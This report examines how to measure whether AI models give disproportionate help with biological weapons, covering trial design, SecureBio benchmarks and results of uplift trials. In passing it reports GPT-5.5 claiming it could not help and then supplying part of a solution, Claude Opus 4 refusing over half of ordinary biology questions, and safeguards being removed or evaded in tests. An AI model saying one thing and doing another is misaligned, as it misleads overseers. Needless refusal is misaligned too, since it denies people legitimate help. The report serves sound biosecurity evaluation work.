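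Detecting a difference between two uplifts takes about four times as many people as detecting a single uplift of the same size. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the same rule of thumb. If researchers split the same 860 people into four groups instead of two, each group is half as large, so the variance of each uplift estimate doubles. Subtracting one estimate from the other doubles the variance again. The researchers would therefore need about 3,440 participants, or 860 in each of the four groups.

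Even this is enough only if one uplift exceeds the other by about five percentage points. Suppose AI raises success from 5% to 10% on the proxy and from 5% to 7.5% on the benign task. Most people would call this disproportionate, because AI adds twice as many successes on the proxy, yet researchers would need nearly 12,800 participants to detect the difference reliably. The guidelines also recommend a stricter significance level of 0.5% for new claims about AI, because early false alarms can mislead researchers in a young field. At that level, the two-group trial needs about 730 people per group, and the four-group trial needs about 5,900 in all.

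A trial of 3,440 people would be expensive. The trial by Hong and colleagues cost $1.9 million and occupied four people for more than a year, according to a researcher who helped to run it and wrote about it for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. At that rate, about $12,400 per participant, the larger trial would cost nearly $43 million. The real figure would be lower, because most of the costs are fixed. The researcher considers skilled staff, particularly people who can manage the logistics, a bigger obstacle than money.

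Researchers could recruit fewer participants by having each one attempt both tasks, half of them with AI throughout and half without. Much of the noise in a trial comes from differences in ability, which partly cancel out when researchers compare each person's two results. If the correlation between those results were 0.5, about 860 people would be enough instead of 3,440. The drawbacks are that everyone has to work twice as long and that skills learned on one task carry over to the other. Varying the order of the tasks helps with the carry-over but doesn't remove it. Researchers can also get more information from each person by recording how many steps they complete, instead of only whether they finish.

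### Who takes part, and with which model

Researchers can't run trials with real terrorists, so they recruit stand-ins, often students. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, warn against relying on groups that are easy to recruit. An AI company's employees may be more technically skilled than many attackers, and people with security clearances may know more about the subject.

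A trial with novices also does not measure how much AI helps experts, which matters for the developers' higher danger levels. Expert teams are harder to recruit, and success is harder to define when the task is original research. If researchers suspect that AI favours misuse only among experts, or only among novices, they need to run all four groups at both skill levels.

Volunteers and attackers also differ in motivation. Researchers can pay bonuses to encourage persistence, but a bonus also gives people in the internet group a reason to consult a chatbot at home. Such cheating shrinks the measured uplift on both tasks, which tends to push the disproportion towards 1 and make AI's help look more equal across the two tasks than it is. Practitioners suggested defences to Paskov and colleagues, including restricted laptops, monitoring and a post-study amnesty for participants who admit to breaking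 the rules.

The researchers must also decide whether to leave the model's refusals on. Leaving them on measures the help an ordinary customer gets, while turning them off measures what the model can do, which is closer to what someone gets after removing the safeguards from an open-weight model. The choice could reverse the result of a four-group trial. If a company's filters blocked most requests about the harmful task and few about the benign one, the disproportion might fall well below 1 even if the unfiltered model helped more with the harmful task. Testing the model both ways would separate the effect of the technology from that of the company's policy.

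People also differ in how well they use AI. A beginner may not realise that a chatbot can examine a photograph of a failed experiment. Hong and colleagues gave everyone four hours of training in AI use before dividing them into groups. Training only the AI group would be a mistake, because its members might learn some biology from the lessons, which would inflate the uplift. In a four-group trial, the training examples should not resemble one task more than the other.

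However, a short course cannot reproduce long experience. One expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues expected little uplift for someone who had never used generative AI, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of learning. A trial may therefore underestimate what people will eventually do with the same model.

### Deadlines and changing models

A trial's deadline can create or hide an effect. If everyone needs ten weeks to finish a task without AI and seven weeks with it, then in an eight-week trial the whole AI group succeeds and nobody else does. In a twelve-week trial, everyone succeeds and AI appears useless. Researchers can avoid this problem by recording how long people take as well as whether they finish. The two tasks also need equally tight deadlines, because a difference in tightness alone could make the uplift differ.

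Models can change during a long trial. One interviewee told Paskov and colleagues that a model had started refusing more requests even though its name stayed the same. Researchers can ask the developer to keep one version available for the whole study, and should at least make sure both AI groups have the same version at any given time.

The model may also be out of date by the end of a long trial. Four new frontier models appeared during the trial that the METR researcher helped to run. Companies often have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and its planned release, so the researcher proposes running large trials about twice a year and using faster tests in between. This schedule suits models whose safeguards the developer can tighten after release, but not releases that nobody can reverse, such as publishing a model's weights.

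### Grading and reporting

Participants know whether they are using a chatbot, and their expectations may affect how hard they try, but the graders don't need to know who used one. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends removing identifying details, shuffling the work from different groups and checking that graders agree with one another. This may not be enough for written answers, because chatbots have a recognisable style and graders can give fluent prose higher marks than the science deserves. Laboratory measurements don't depend on writing style, so they are better evidence where the task allows them.

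Before collecting any data, the researchers should publish their plan, a practice known as *preregistration*. With three possible scales and five pairs of tasks, they could choose from at least fifteen headline results, and some may look striking by chance. The plan should name one main result and describe how the researchers will calculate it. Recording predictions also helps. The METR researcher thinks the trial by Hong and colleagues was informative partly because its result surprised most of the experts who had made forecasts.

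Readers need enough detail to judge what the researchers did. One interviewee complained to Paskov and colleagues that developers often don't report whether participants had a day or a week, or whether they took a multiple-choice exam or planned something in depth.

STREAM, the reporting standard that McCaslin and colleagues drew up after consulting 23 experts, addresses this kind of gap. It has 28 criteria for the reports that developers publish with new models, and each criterion has a minimum version and a full version. Among other things, a developer should explain:

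- which threat the test relates to, and what score would count as worrying or reassuring
- which version of the model the testers used, and with which safeguards
- how the graders worked and how often they agreed
- how people performed on the same test, or why such a comparison isn't possible
- what evidence would have changed the developer's conclusion.

The standard allows a developer to leave out a detail that could help an attacker and show it instead to an independent body, which then makes a public statement. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 with the criteria, although the companies had written the reports before the standard existed.

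STREAM assesses how well a developer reports a test, so a poor test can still receive a good mark if it is fully described. Its first version covers tests of a model alone and offers only provisional advice on trials with people. None of the 28 criteria requires results on a matched benign task, so a developer could meet them all without testing whether the model gives disproportionate help with biological weapons.

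### Harmless proxies measure general help with biology

Even a large, well-run trial with four groups only compares two benign tasks, the proxy and its matched benign task, because the proxy involves a safe organism or a routine technique that legitimate laboratories work with every day.

A weapons project can be divided into two parts. One part consists of skills shared with ordinary biology, such as following a protocol and working out why an experiment failed. The other part is distinctive to weapons work and includes obtaining controlled materials without attracting attention. A safe proxy contains mainly the shared part, so if the researchers match the benign task to it well, they should expect a disproportion close to 1 however much AI helps with the distinctive part. Suppose AI doubles the chance of success at the shared work and triples it at the distinctive work. The proxy would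 show a twofold uplift, the same as the benign task, even though AI had multiplied the whole project's chance of success by six.

A result well above 1 would be hard to interpret too. It might mean that AI helps more with the skills that weapons work relies on most, or that the researchers matched the tasks badly. To tell these apart, they would need several pairs of tasks and a persuasive account of which skills the proxies shared.

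Proxies are still useful for measuring absolute uplift. If AI greatly improves a novice's success at the shared laboratory work, it has lowered a barrier that weapon-makers also face. A null result is weaker evidence. As one expert told Paskov and colleagues, finding no uplift on one route to a harmful outcome doesn't rule out uplift on others.

Researchers can partly remedy this by asking specialists, before anyone sees the results, how closely the proxy resembles the real task and what a given score would imply. They can also study the distinctive part on paper, by having participants write plans under secure conditions and comparing these with plans for an equally complicated legitimate project. But many of the practitioners whom McCaslin and colleagues interviewed were highly doubtful that written plans represent realistic threats, since a plan that impresses a grader may fail in the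 laboratory. So a single trial can come close to real laboratory work or to real harmful intent, but it can't safely do both.

### Results that would count for and against each reading

An inconclusive trial is not evidence that AI helps equally with both tasks. Suppose researchers estimate the disproportion at 1.1, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.5 to 2.4. The data would be consistent with AI helping benign work twice as much as misuse, or misuse twice as much as benign work. To claim equality, the researchers should decide in advance how large a difference they would ignore, perhaps anything between 0.8 and 1.25, and then show that the whole interval lies inside that range.

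With that condition in place, the five meanings of "special" predict different results:

| Claim | Results that would support it | Results that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| AI adds more than earlier general technologies did | The step from internet to AI raises success on the proxy by more than the step from books to internet | AI adds little to the internet, or less than the internet added to books |
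| AI helps harmful biology more than comparable harmless work | Disproportion is clearly above 1 across several well-matched pairs of tasks | Disproportion is below 1, or inside the preset range around 1, including on the distinctive parts of harmful work |
| AI helps biological misuse more than other misuse | Similar people gain more on biological tasks than on cyber and other harmful tasks with equal starting rates | They gain as much or more on the other tasks |
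| AI helps equally, but the harm in biology is larger | Uplift is similar across fields, and the added expected deaths are far higher in biology | Attacks with contagious agents stay so unlikely, even with AI, that biology adds fewer expected deaths than other fields |
| AI helps attackers more than defenders | AI brings attacks forward by more than it brings forward working defences | AI brings forward working defences by at least as much |

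The usual two-group trial only partly tests the claim about earlier technologies. It shows whether AI adds something to the internet, but not whether it adds more than the internet once did. Testing that would require a third group with only printed books. If 5% succeeded with books, 10% with the internet and 12% with the internet and AI, then AI would help, but its risk ratio of 1.2 would be well below the internet's 2.0.

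Comparing biology with other kinds of misuse is easier in that it doesn't require a benign task. In an Amazon study, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) compared planning tasks for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A full test would also include cyberattacks, which are harder to match with these planning tasks because a participant can complete an attack at a keyboard.

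When comparing attackers with defenders, how soon each side is ready matters more than its success rate. Suppose AI cuts an attacker's preparation from 24 months to 12. It also cuts the design of a vaccine from three months to one, but testing and manufacture still take nine months. The attacker is then ready twelve months sooner, while the vaccine is ready only two months sooner. A trial that measured only design work on the defenders' side would wrongly suggest that AI helps them more, because vaccine design becomes three times as fast and the attacker's preparation only twice as fast.

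## Tests of models without human users

Trials with people are slow and expensive, so developers rely heavily on tests that a model takes alone. Researchers give the model a set of questions, mark its answers and compare its score with human experts' scores. According to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, automatically marked question sets, known as *benchmarks*, made up around 40% of Anthropic's biological risk evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Benchmarks are popular partly because their results are easy to compare between companies and over time.

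A test without human users can't measure uplift. However, researchers can give the same model questions on dangerous pathogens and on ordinary biology to see whether it is unusually good at the questions on pathogens.

### The four question sets

SecureBio wrote the four question sets that allow this comparison. Two cover biology in general:

- The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (MBCT) has 200 questions about techniques that any molecular biology laboratory needs, and about what to do when they fail.
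- World-Class Biology (WCB) has 96 questions about research problems. They require knowledge that only a handful of specialists have, such as how to interpret an unusual experimental result.

The other two concern viruses:

- The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) asks how to fix virology experiments that have gone wrong, often with an image to interpret. It leaves out general molecular biology methods and anything openly hazardous.
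- The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT) has 100 questions about laboratory work with viruses that biosecurity experts consider especially open to misuse.

SecureBio published a paper on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) in 2025. That year, about three dozen leading virologists answered portions of its 322 questions and averaged 22%, according to the Hindustan Times. *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals* (Cai, 2025) reported that OpenAI's GPT-4o matched the median virologist. In April 2026, SecureBio tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0% and beat every expert who had taken the test.

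*2025 in Review* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026) explains that the other three sets are private. Keeping them private makes it less likely that a model has seen the answers during training, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the questions.

### How the marking works

The MBCT, VCT and HPCT use *exact-match scoring*. Each question lists four to ten statements, and the model gets credit only if it selects every correct statement and no incorrect ones. If three statements are correct and the model picks only two, it gets no credit for that question. The final score is the share of questions the model answers entirely correctly.

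A question with four statements has 15 possible selections, and one with ten has 1,023, so a random guess is right at most about 7% of the time, compared with 25% on an ordinary four-option test.

Exact-match scoring also magnifies differences in ability. Suppose every question has seven statements and people judge each one independently. Someone who judges 80% of the statements correctly would get 21% (0.8⁷) of the questions fully right, while someone who judges 91% correctly would get 52%. A score two and a half times as high can come from a much smaller advantage in knowledge.

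WCB requires written answers. Graders check each one against a list of points a good answer must include and errors it must avoid.

### Does skill with pathogens follow skill with biology?

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) has results on all four tests for 13 open-weight models, including the company's own, Beam. Reflection ran each test three times on every model. It used a revised version of VCT, and only the 107 questions that don't need an image. Three LLMs voted on whether each WCB answer was correct.

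| Test | Beam's score | Beam's rank | Highest score | Expert reference | Beam ÷ experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBCT (general) | 48.5% | 8th | 59.3% (Kimi K3) | 33% | 1.5 |
| WCB (general) | 37.9% | 8th | 47.9% (Kimi K3) | 14% | 2.7 |
| VCT (virology) | 52% | Joint 3rd | 56.4% (GLM-5.2) | 21.1% | 2.5 |
| HPCT (pathogens) | 61% | 1st | 61% (Beam) | 31% | 2.0 |

Beam ranked in the middle on both general tests but at the top on human pathogens. At first sight, this suggests that skill with pathogens is largely separate from skill with biology in general.

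But Beam's first place means very little, because the top five models on the HPCT were within one percentage point of each other. Beam got 61% and Kimi K3 got 60%, a difference of about three answers out of 300. Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 Max, the two best models on both general tests, were also among those five, so being good at general biology didn't stop a model from doing well on pathogens.

Beam's improvement relative to Kimi K3 is harder to dismiss. Beam trailed Kimi K3 by 10.8 points on the MBCT and led it by one point on the HPCT, a swing of 11.8 points. If the test questions are random samples of all the questions SecureBio might have asked, the 95% margin of error on that swing is roughly 17 points. The real margin is probably smaller because both models answered the same questions, but chance could still explain much of the swing.

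Beam also narrowly beat Kimi K3 on the VCT, which is some evidence that Beam is stronger in virology. GLM-5.2 has a similar profile. It came first on the VCT and second on the HPCT, but scored at least six points below Kimi K3 on the MBCT. Virology therefore seems to be a partly separate strength among models of similar overall ability, perhaps because their developers trained them on different scientific texts.

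Beam did less well on other tests of abilities that might worry a biosecurity expert. Reflection AI used two SecureBio tasks in which a model must design DNA sequences on a computer instead of answering questions. Beam came eleventh of the 13 models on both, though each task involved only ten sequences. On a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to chemical weapons, it scored 62.4%, near the bottom of a range from 58.6% to 78.2%.

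### Comparing models with experts

The ratio of Beam's score to the expert reference is another way to check for a bias towards pathogens. The largest ratio (2.7, on WCB) and the smallest (1.5, on the MBCT) both come from general tests. The two virus tests lie between them, so the ratios show no clear divide between ordinary and dangerous biology.

The choice of scale matters here, as it does in trials with people. In percentage points, Beam's lead over the experts was largest on the two virus tests, at 30.9 on the VCT and 30 on the HPCT. It was 23.9 on WCB and 15.5 on the MBCT.

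The human reference scores also differ in meaning. For the MBCT and HPCT, SecureBio gives a score above the median for experts, who answered only questions suited to their specialities. For the VCT, the reference is the experts' accuracy on the text-only questions. For the WCB, it is a score above the average for biologists with doctorates, who were bound to do badly because the questions were written to require very rare knowledge. The low human score accounts for part of the large ratio on WCB.

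The fairest comparison is between the MBCT and the HPCT. SecureBio modelled both on the VCT, both are text-only, and they are about equally hard for experts, with expert reference scores of 33% and 31%. Together they resemble a benign task matched with a harmful proxy, although they measure what a model knows, not how much it helps anyone.

On these two tests, models do better with pathogens. Beam scored 1.97 times the expert reference on the HPCT and 1.47 times on the MBCT, a ratio of 1.34. A ratio of 1 would mean an equal advantage over experts in both subjects. The ratio is about 1.08 for Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 Max, and at least 1.2 for the other two leaders on the HPCT. The pre-release GPT-5.5 also scored higher on an earlier version of the HPCT (64.7%) than on the MBCT (56.2%).

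This is the strongest sign in these tests that models might do especially well at dangerous biology, but it is weak evidence. The models were singled out because they led the pathogen test, which biases the comparison towards pathogens. The result also depends on the two groups of experts being equally good at their subjects, which nobody has shown. If the reference score on the HPCT were 33.4% instead of 31%, Kimi K3's advantage would disappear, but Beam's would not.

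### When a model won't answer

A model can do badly on these tests because it refuses to answer. Claude Opus 4 refused more than half of the MBCT and over 90% of the HPCT, according to SecureBio, while GPT-5.4 refused 35% of the HPCT. Counting those refusals as mistakes would greatly understate the models' knowledge of pathogens. Leaving them out could inflate a model's score, because the questions it answers may be easier than the rest.

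On the MBCT, VCT and HPCT, Reflection AI counted refusals as mistakes and didn't record how many there were. But Beam's result on pathogens is unlikely to come from a greater willingness to answer. Reflection also ran BioTIER, a SecureBio test with 398 requests that a model should refuse and 144 that it should answer. Beam refused 64.6% of the dangerous requests, more than any other model except Muse Glimmer, and answered 97.2% of the harmless ones. Ten of the 13 models refused fewer than 36% of the dangerous requests.

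How much a model knows about hazards and how readily it discusses them are fairly separate. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) compared models' scores on hazardous biology with how often they refused harmful requests, and suggested that the two might be independent. In *FUSE*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 12 commercial models on chemistry and biology. They measured how much each model knew, how well it resisted persistent attempts to make it misbehave, and how usable its harmful answers were when those attempts succeeded. The correlations between these measures ranged from 0.33 to 0.56, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

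A high score for knowledge therefore doesn't show how much help a malicious customer would get. Nor does a refusal. SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 sometimes said it couldn't help with a task and then gave part of the solution.

### Hazardous knowledge and general ability

The 13 models in Reflection's comparison are all fairly strong. Researchers get a clearer view of how hazardous knowledge relates to general ability when they include weak models too. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, did this with 26 chat models, in three steps:

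1. They collected each model's scores on 12 general benchmarks, including tests of logic, mathematics and medicine, and put the scores on a common scale.
2. They used principal component analysis, a statistical method, to find the weighted combination of benchmarks on which the models differed most. This single number captured about 71% of the variation between models, and they used it as a measure of general capability.
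3. They ranked the models by general capability and by their scores on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to weapons. They then calculated how closely the two rankings agreed.

The rankings agreed closely. The correlation between general capability and hazardous knowledge was 0.875 for biology, 0.811 for chemistry and 0.860 for cybersecurity. The paper gives these figures with a minus sign because it treats more hazardous knowledge as a worse score. Hazardous biology knowledge correlated even more strongly with the computing power used in training, at 0.911.

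In the same paper, scores on GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry, had a correlation of 0.777 with general capability. Hazardous biology scores therefore followed general capability at least as closely as scores in ordinary advanced science did. The correlation for hazardous biology was also similar to those for hazardous chemistry and cybersecurity, which does not support the idea that biology is a special case among kinds of misuse.

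Some of the closeness comes from the choice of models. Ren and colleagues included tiny models as well as large ones, and a tiny model does badly at almost everything. Similarly, height and weight are more closely related in a group of children and adults than in a basketball team. This may be why the 2024 rankings agreed so well while Beam's position changed so much from test to test.

More recent work also finds that most abilities rise together. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed ten standard benchmarks across 156 models and found that one general factor explained 75% of the variation. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reviews other studies that found average correlations of 0.56 and 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. These figures are compatible with particular strengths, such as Beam's in virology.

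Biology scores have also risen. The Bio Capabilities Index, which combines several biosecurity tests into one number, has risen clearly across successive generations of models, according to SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*. Some newer models score lower than their predecessors because they refuse more questions. Jin and colleagues found that knowledge of chemical and biological hazards increased within every family of models they tested, over 41 months of releases.

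### What the correlations can't show

The simplest explanation for these results is that more computing power, more scientific text and better reasoning improve a model's answers about pathogens along with its answers about other subjects. A model can therefore become good at dangerous biology without anyone intending it. But these results are for models trained in the usual way, and developers may be able to weaken the link between general ability and dangerous biology by removing hazardous material from the training data.

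Two abilities can be closely correlated without rising equally fast. Suppose that three models score 40%, 45% and 50% on general biology, and 20%, 40% and 60% on pathogens. The models rank in the same order on both tests, so the rank correlation is 1. From the first model to the third, however, the pathogen score triples while the general score rises by only a quarter. A correlation doesn't measure the size of these gains, so finding out whether progress favours dangerous biology requires comparing gains on matched tests.

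A correlation also cannot show how much a model helps a person, because that depends on what the person already knows. If a model is equally good at routine laboratory methods and at virology, a biology graduate might still learn almost nothing from it about the routine methods and a great deal about virology.

People may also fail to get the right answer out of a model that has it. Novices who took the VCT with help from LLMs scored 28%, according to the Hindustan Times, while the latest models alone scored between 55% and 61%. In a 20-person planning exercise that Reflection AI ran, Beam's users did no better than Kimi K3's, although Beam ranked first on the pathogen test. Mueller and Donoughe of SecureBio say it is still an open question how scores on their benchmarks translate into real-world risk.

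## Trials in which people answer questions or write plans

The cheapest trials of uplift are done entirely at a desk. Participants answer biology questions or write a plan for an attack, with or without AI, and experts mark the results. Unlike tests of a model alone, these trials capture what happens when someone asks a poor question or ignores a correct answer. They don't show whether anyone could carry out the plan.

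### From null results to a measurable gain

Two trials published in 2024 found little effect. RAND asked 15 teams to plan a biological attack, some with the internet alone and others with an LLM as well. Experts rated the two sets of plans about equally viable. In their summary of earlier trials, Gupta and colleagues give a p-value of 0.64 for the difference, which means that a difference at least as large would appear about two times in three if the LLMs had no effect.

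OpenAI's trial had 50 experts and 50 students, some of whom could use GPT-4. The AI users scored slightly higher, but the differences weren't statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons. On a ten-point accuracy scale, GPT-4 added 0.88 points to the experts' average and 0.25 to the students'. If the gap between the two groups is real, GPT-4 helped the experts more, contrary to Amodei's assumption that AI helps the unskilled most.

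The first large effect came in May 2025, in a small Anthropic trial in which people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. According to Gupta and colleagues, people using Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as people with only the internet, and those using Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model, scored 1.70 times as high. Anthropic's *System card* for the two models includes the trial among several tests that led to the stricter safeguards on Opus 4.

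Better models probably explain part of the change since 2024. But RAND's participants had also struggled with refusals, whereas Anthropic had removed Claude's safeguards. The 2.53 figure is a ratio of marks, not success rates, so a plan can score two and a half times as high as another and still contain a mistake that would make it fail. Anthropic also reported the figure without a significance test.

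### What newer models add for trained biologists

Mistakes of that kind were common in a trial that Anthropic published in April 2026 with its Claude Mythos Preview model. The participants were PhD-level biologists with no background in weapons or biodefence. They had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for producing a virus that is hard to make, even with a published method. Graders marked each protocol out of 96 and checked it for 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure.

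The 12 people who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures in their protocols, compared with 6.6 for the 10 who used an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. Their protocols were also significantly better than those of the six people who had only the internet. But nobody produced a complete protocol. The best one had two critical failures, and Anthropic had decided that an average below 1.8 would be notable. Mythos Preview also wrote five protocols on its own, which averaged 4.0 critical failures, so the biologists' training added no measurable improvement.

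Accounts of the overall scores in this trial differ. In one, the Mythos Preview group earned 0.64 of the available marks and the internet-only group earned 0.37, a ratio of 1.7. *Section 2*, an online summary of Anthropic's results, gives the internet-only score as 0.27, which would make the ratio 2.4. Anthropic's chart includes a second internet-only group, 11 people from an earlier trial, so the two figures may describe different groups. The model helped in both accounts, but neither ratio is reliable with a control group as small as six.

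Anthropic also asked more than a dozen specialists to try to develop catastrophic weapons with Mythos Preview's help and to rate its usefulness from 0 to 4. The median rating was 2, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time. Several specialists thought it helped most in fields the user knew least about, though one pointed out that people also notice fewer errors outside their own field. The specialists praised it for condensing weeks of reading across disciplines into one session, which would be just as useful to a vaccine researcher.

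Anthropic acknowledges this overlap. At the time, its CB-2 threshold for novel weapons covered any model that could "significantly help" certain attackers. The company conceded that the literal wording covered Mythos Preview and many other models, simply because they make people more productive in general. It reworded the threshold the following month. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, Anthropic calls the new wording a clarification and not a change of substance.

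Anthropic was more worried about the next model, Claude Mythos 5. In June 2026 it judged that the model fell short of CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced threat actors. Its concern extends to governments, and it cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes, which the raw abilities of advanced models could accelerate.

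The test that pointed most strongly towards CB-2 used a harmless task. Anthropic paired each of six PhD-level biologists with a specialist in using LLMs and gave the pairs 16 hours to design a way to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Three of the biologists were experts in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist pairs outperformed all three expert pairs on scientific quality and feasibility. Graders estimated that the work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

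Anthropic had five other three-person teams use Mythos 5 to plan a biological catastrophe. The teams reported moderate to high uplift on most steps, but every plan had critical gaps. These results are only weak evidence that the model is more successful at crop protection than at planning a catastrophe, because the tasks and teams differed and nobody in the crop exercise worked without AI. The 72.5 days is therefore the graders' estimate, not a measured control result.

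Anthropic nevertheless treated success at crop protection as a warning about weapons. Like the consistency challenge, that inference depends on the two kinds of work requiring similar skills, so it supports the claim that uplift is substantial but not that it is disproportionate.

In September, Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.1, like its other recent models, fell short of CB-2. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* points out that this decision rests mostly on exercises with people, in which the model failed to show good strategic judgement or expert-level ideas. The exercises were small and depended on experts' opinions, so a different panel might have reached a different conclusion.

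### Novices on pathogens and on general biology

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) allows a more direct comparison of dangerous and ordinary biology. The trial tested novices on eight sets of tasks, including SecureBio's two tests on viruses and its two on general biology. "In silico" means done on a computer.

The 57 participants had little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten of them, with backgrounds such as English literature and film, worked through six sets of questions over two months. They alternated between having access to LLMs and having only the internet, so most of the comparison was between the same people under different conditions. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program. Each typically completed one long computer task, either with or without LLMs.

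People in the AI group could switch between several models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, later, Claude Opus 4. People in the control group could search the web with AI summaries turned off.

The novices did better with LLMs on seven of the eight sets. Zhang and colleagues describe them as 4.16 times as accurate overall (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). However, accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, which is only about three and a half times as high, and the paper labels the interval as one for an odds ratio, so 4.16 appears to be the ratio of the odds. The effect is still large, but more than four out of five answers were wrong even with AI.

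The table gives results for five of the tasks. Zhang and colleagues show the control group's MBCT score only in a chart, but the gain from using LLMs on that task cannot exceed the LLM group's score.

| Task | Internet only | With LLMs | Gain in points | Risk ratio | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBCT (general) | In chart only | 25.3% | At most 25.3 | – | 32.5% |
| VCT (virology) | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.6 | 5.4 | 22.2% |
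| HPCT (pathogens) | 10.4% | 41.3% | 30.9 | 4.0 | 31.0% |
| Coding task on DNA fragments | 16.7% | 77.8% | 61.1 | 4.7 | – |
| Long virology design task | 58.2% | 53.4% | −4.8 | 0.9 | – |

The MBCT and HPCT are again the best pair to compare. LLMs added 30.9 percentage points on pathogens and at most 25.3 on general biology, so the gain in percentage points was larger for the dangerous subject.

The risk ratio for general biology could be higher or lower than the 4.0 for pathogens. It was higher if the control group got fewer than about 6.4% of the MBCT questions right. A score that low is plausible because random guessing could produce a score close to it.

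Chance could also explain the difference in points. The trial used 40 questions from each test. If each condition produced about 40 answers per test, the 95% margin of error on the difference between the two gains is about 24 points. The trial is therefore weak evidence that AI helps novices more with pathogens than with general biology, and it is compatible with equal help or the reverse.

The high ratio on the virology test also depends on very few correct answers. A score of 5.1% on 60 questions is about three correct answers, which is no better than guessing. One more correct answer would have lowered the ratio from 5.4 to about 4.2.

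On the long virology design task, the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues had given both groups the main scientific paper they needed, and suggest that this made the task a test of reading rather than of searching for information. If they're right, LLMs helped on the other tasks largely by finding and combining information, and would help someone who already had the right documents less. But the task had other problems, including a required section that the researchers accidentally left out of the instructions.

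Four of the tests had expert scores for comparison, and novices with LLMs beat the experts on all but the MBCT. But the comparison favours the novices because they had up to an hour and a half for each virology or pathogen question, while the experts had 15 to 30 minutes. The result shows that a beginner with time and an LLM can answer difficult questions, but it doesn't show that the beginner has a virologist's expertise.

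The novices with LLMs often did worse than the LLMs alone. On the MBCT, the best model alone scored 49.2%, while the novices scored 25.3%. Participants who deferred more to the models tended to do better. These results suggest that the uplift came mainly from passing on the models' answers, and that users will generally gain most in the subjects where their model is strongest. The novices did better than the best model alone on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, where they scored 27.8% with LLMs and the model scored 21.1%.

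The novices also judged their own answers poorly. When those using LLMs reported complete confidence, they scored about 45% on average. Someone following a long laboratory procedure could lose weeks to a single mistake they were sure was right.

Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of participants with LLMs gave no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. They conclude that safeguards hardly hinder this kind of use. That figure deserves little weight because it comes from LLMs that labelled the participants' notes. The same process recorded refusals by a model for 22% of participants in the control condition, who had no model. Participants who were refused could also switch to another company's model.

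### Biological plans compared with other weapons plans

The largest of these trials compared biological weapons with chemical, radiological and nuclear ones. A radiological weapon harms people with radiation or radioactive contamination, without a nuclear explosion. Amazon ran the trial with Nemesys Insights, whose specialists in such weapons helped to design it. Gupta and colleagues invited more than 7,000 people and report 527 participants, although their group sizes add up to 531. Each participant wrote a plan for one of the four types of weapon.

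Participants in the chemical, biological and radiological groups had taken at least one relevant university-level course but hadn't finished a degree in the field. The nuclear group needed no scientific background. Each person received a description of an attacker, a weapon and a target, then planned each stage, from obtaining materials to avoiding capture. In the first three groups' scenarios, a lone attacker with $7,500 wanted to cause at least 100 casualties. In the nuclear scenario, a smuggler with $75,000 had to acquire material and move it across a border.

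Participants worked in one of three groups:

- The control group planned for six hours with an ordinary search engine.
- The AI group planned for six hours with a model that Amazon had not yet released.
- The crossover group planned without the model on the first day, then revised its plans with the model for four hours on a second day.

At least two scientific experts and two specialists in terrorism or security graded each plan without knowing whether its author had used AI. Facilitators had removed giveaways such as "the LLM told me". The graders scored each stage for accuracy and completeness, and estimated the chances that the stage and the whole plan would succeed. When their scores were far apart, another expert graded the plan.

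Gupta and colleagues counted uplift as "material" only if AI raised the average on at least one measure by a tenth of the scale. The increase also had to be statistically significant after a correction for the number of measures tested. Both conditions had to hold when people planned from scratch and again when they revised an existing plan.

Only the radiological plans met this rule. Biology showed the least uplift of the four. AI improved some operational parts of the chemical plans during revision, but not the science.

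The table also shows how often experts judged the model's instruction to be as good as that of an experienced teacher with a doctorate. The last result is the graders' estimate of how likely the AI-assisted plans were to succeed, with the study's threshold for concern in brackets.

| Type of plan | Material uplift | Expert-level instruction | Chance of delivering the weapon | Chance of mass casualties |
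|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | No | 69% | 11% (55%) | 11% (3%) |
| Biological | No | 19% | 7% (26%) | 2.6% (4%) |
| Radiological | Yes | 68% | 23% (7%) | 21% (2%) |
| Nuclear | No | 26% | 8% (17%) | Not assessed |

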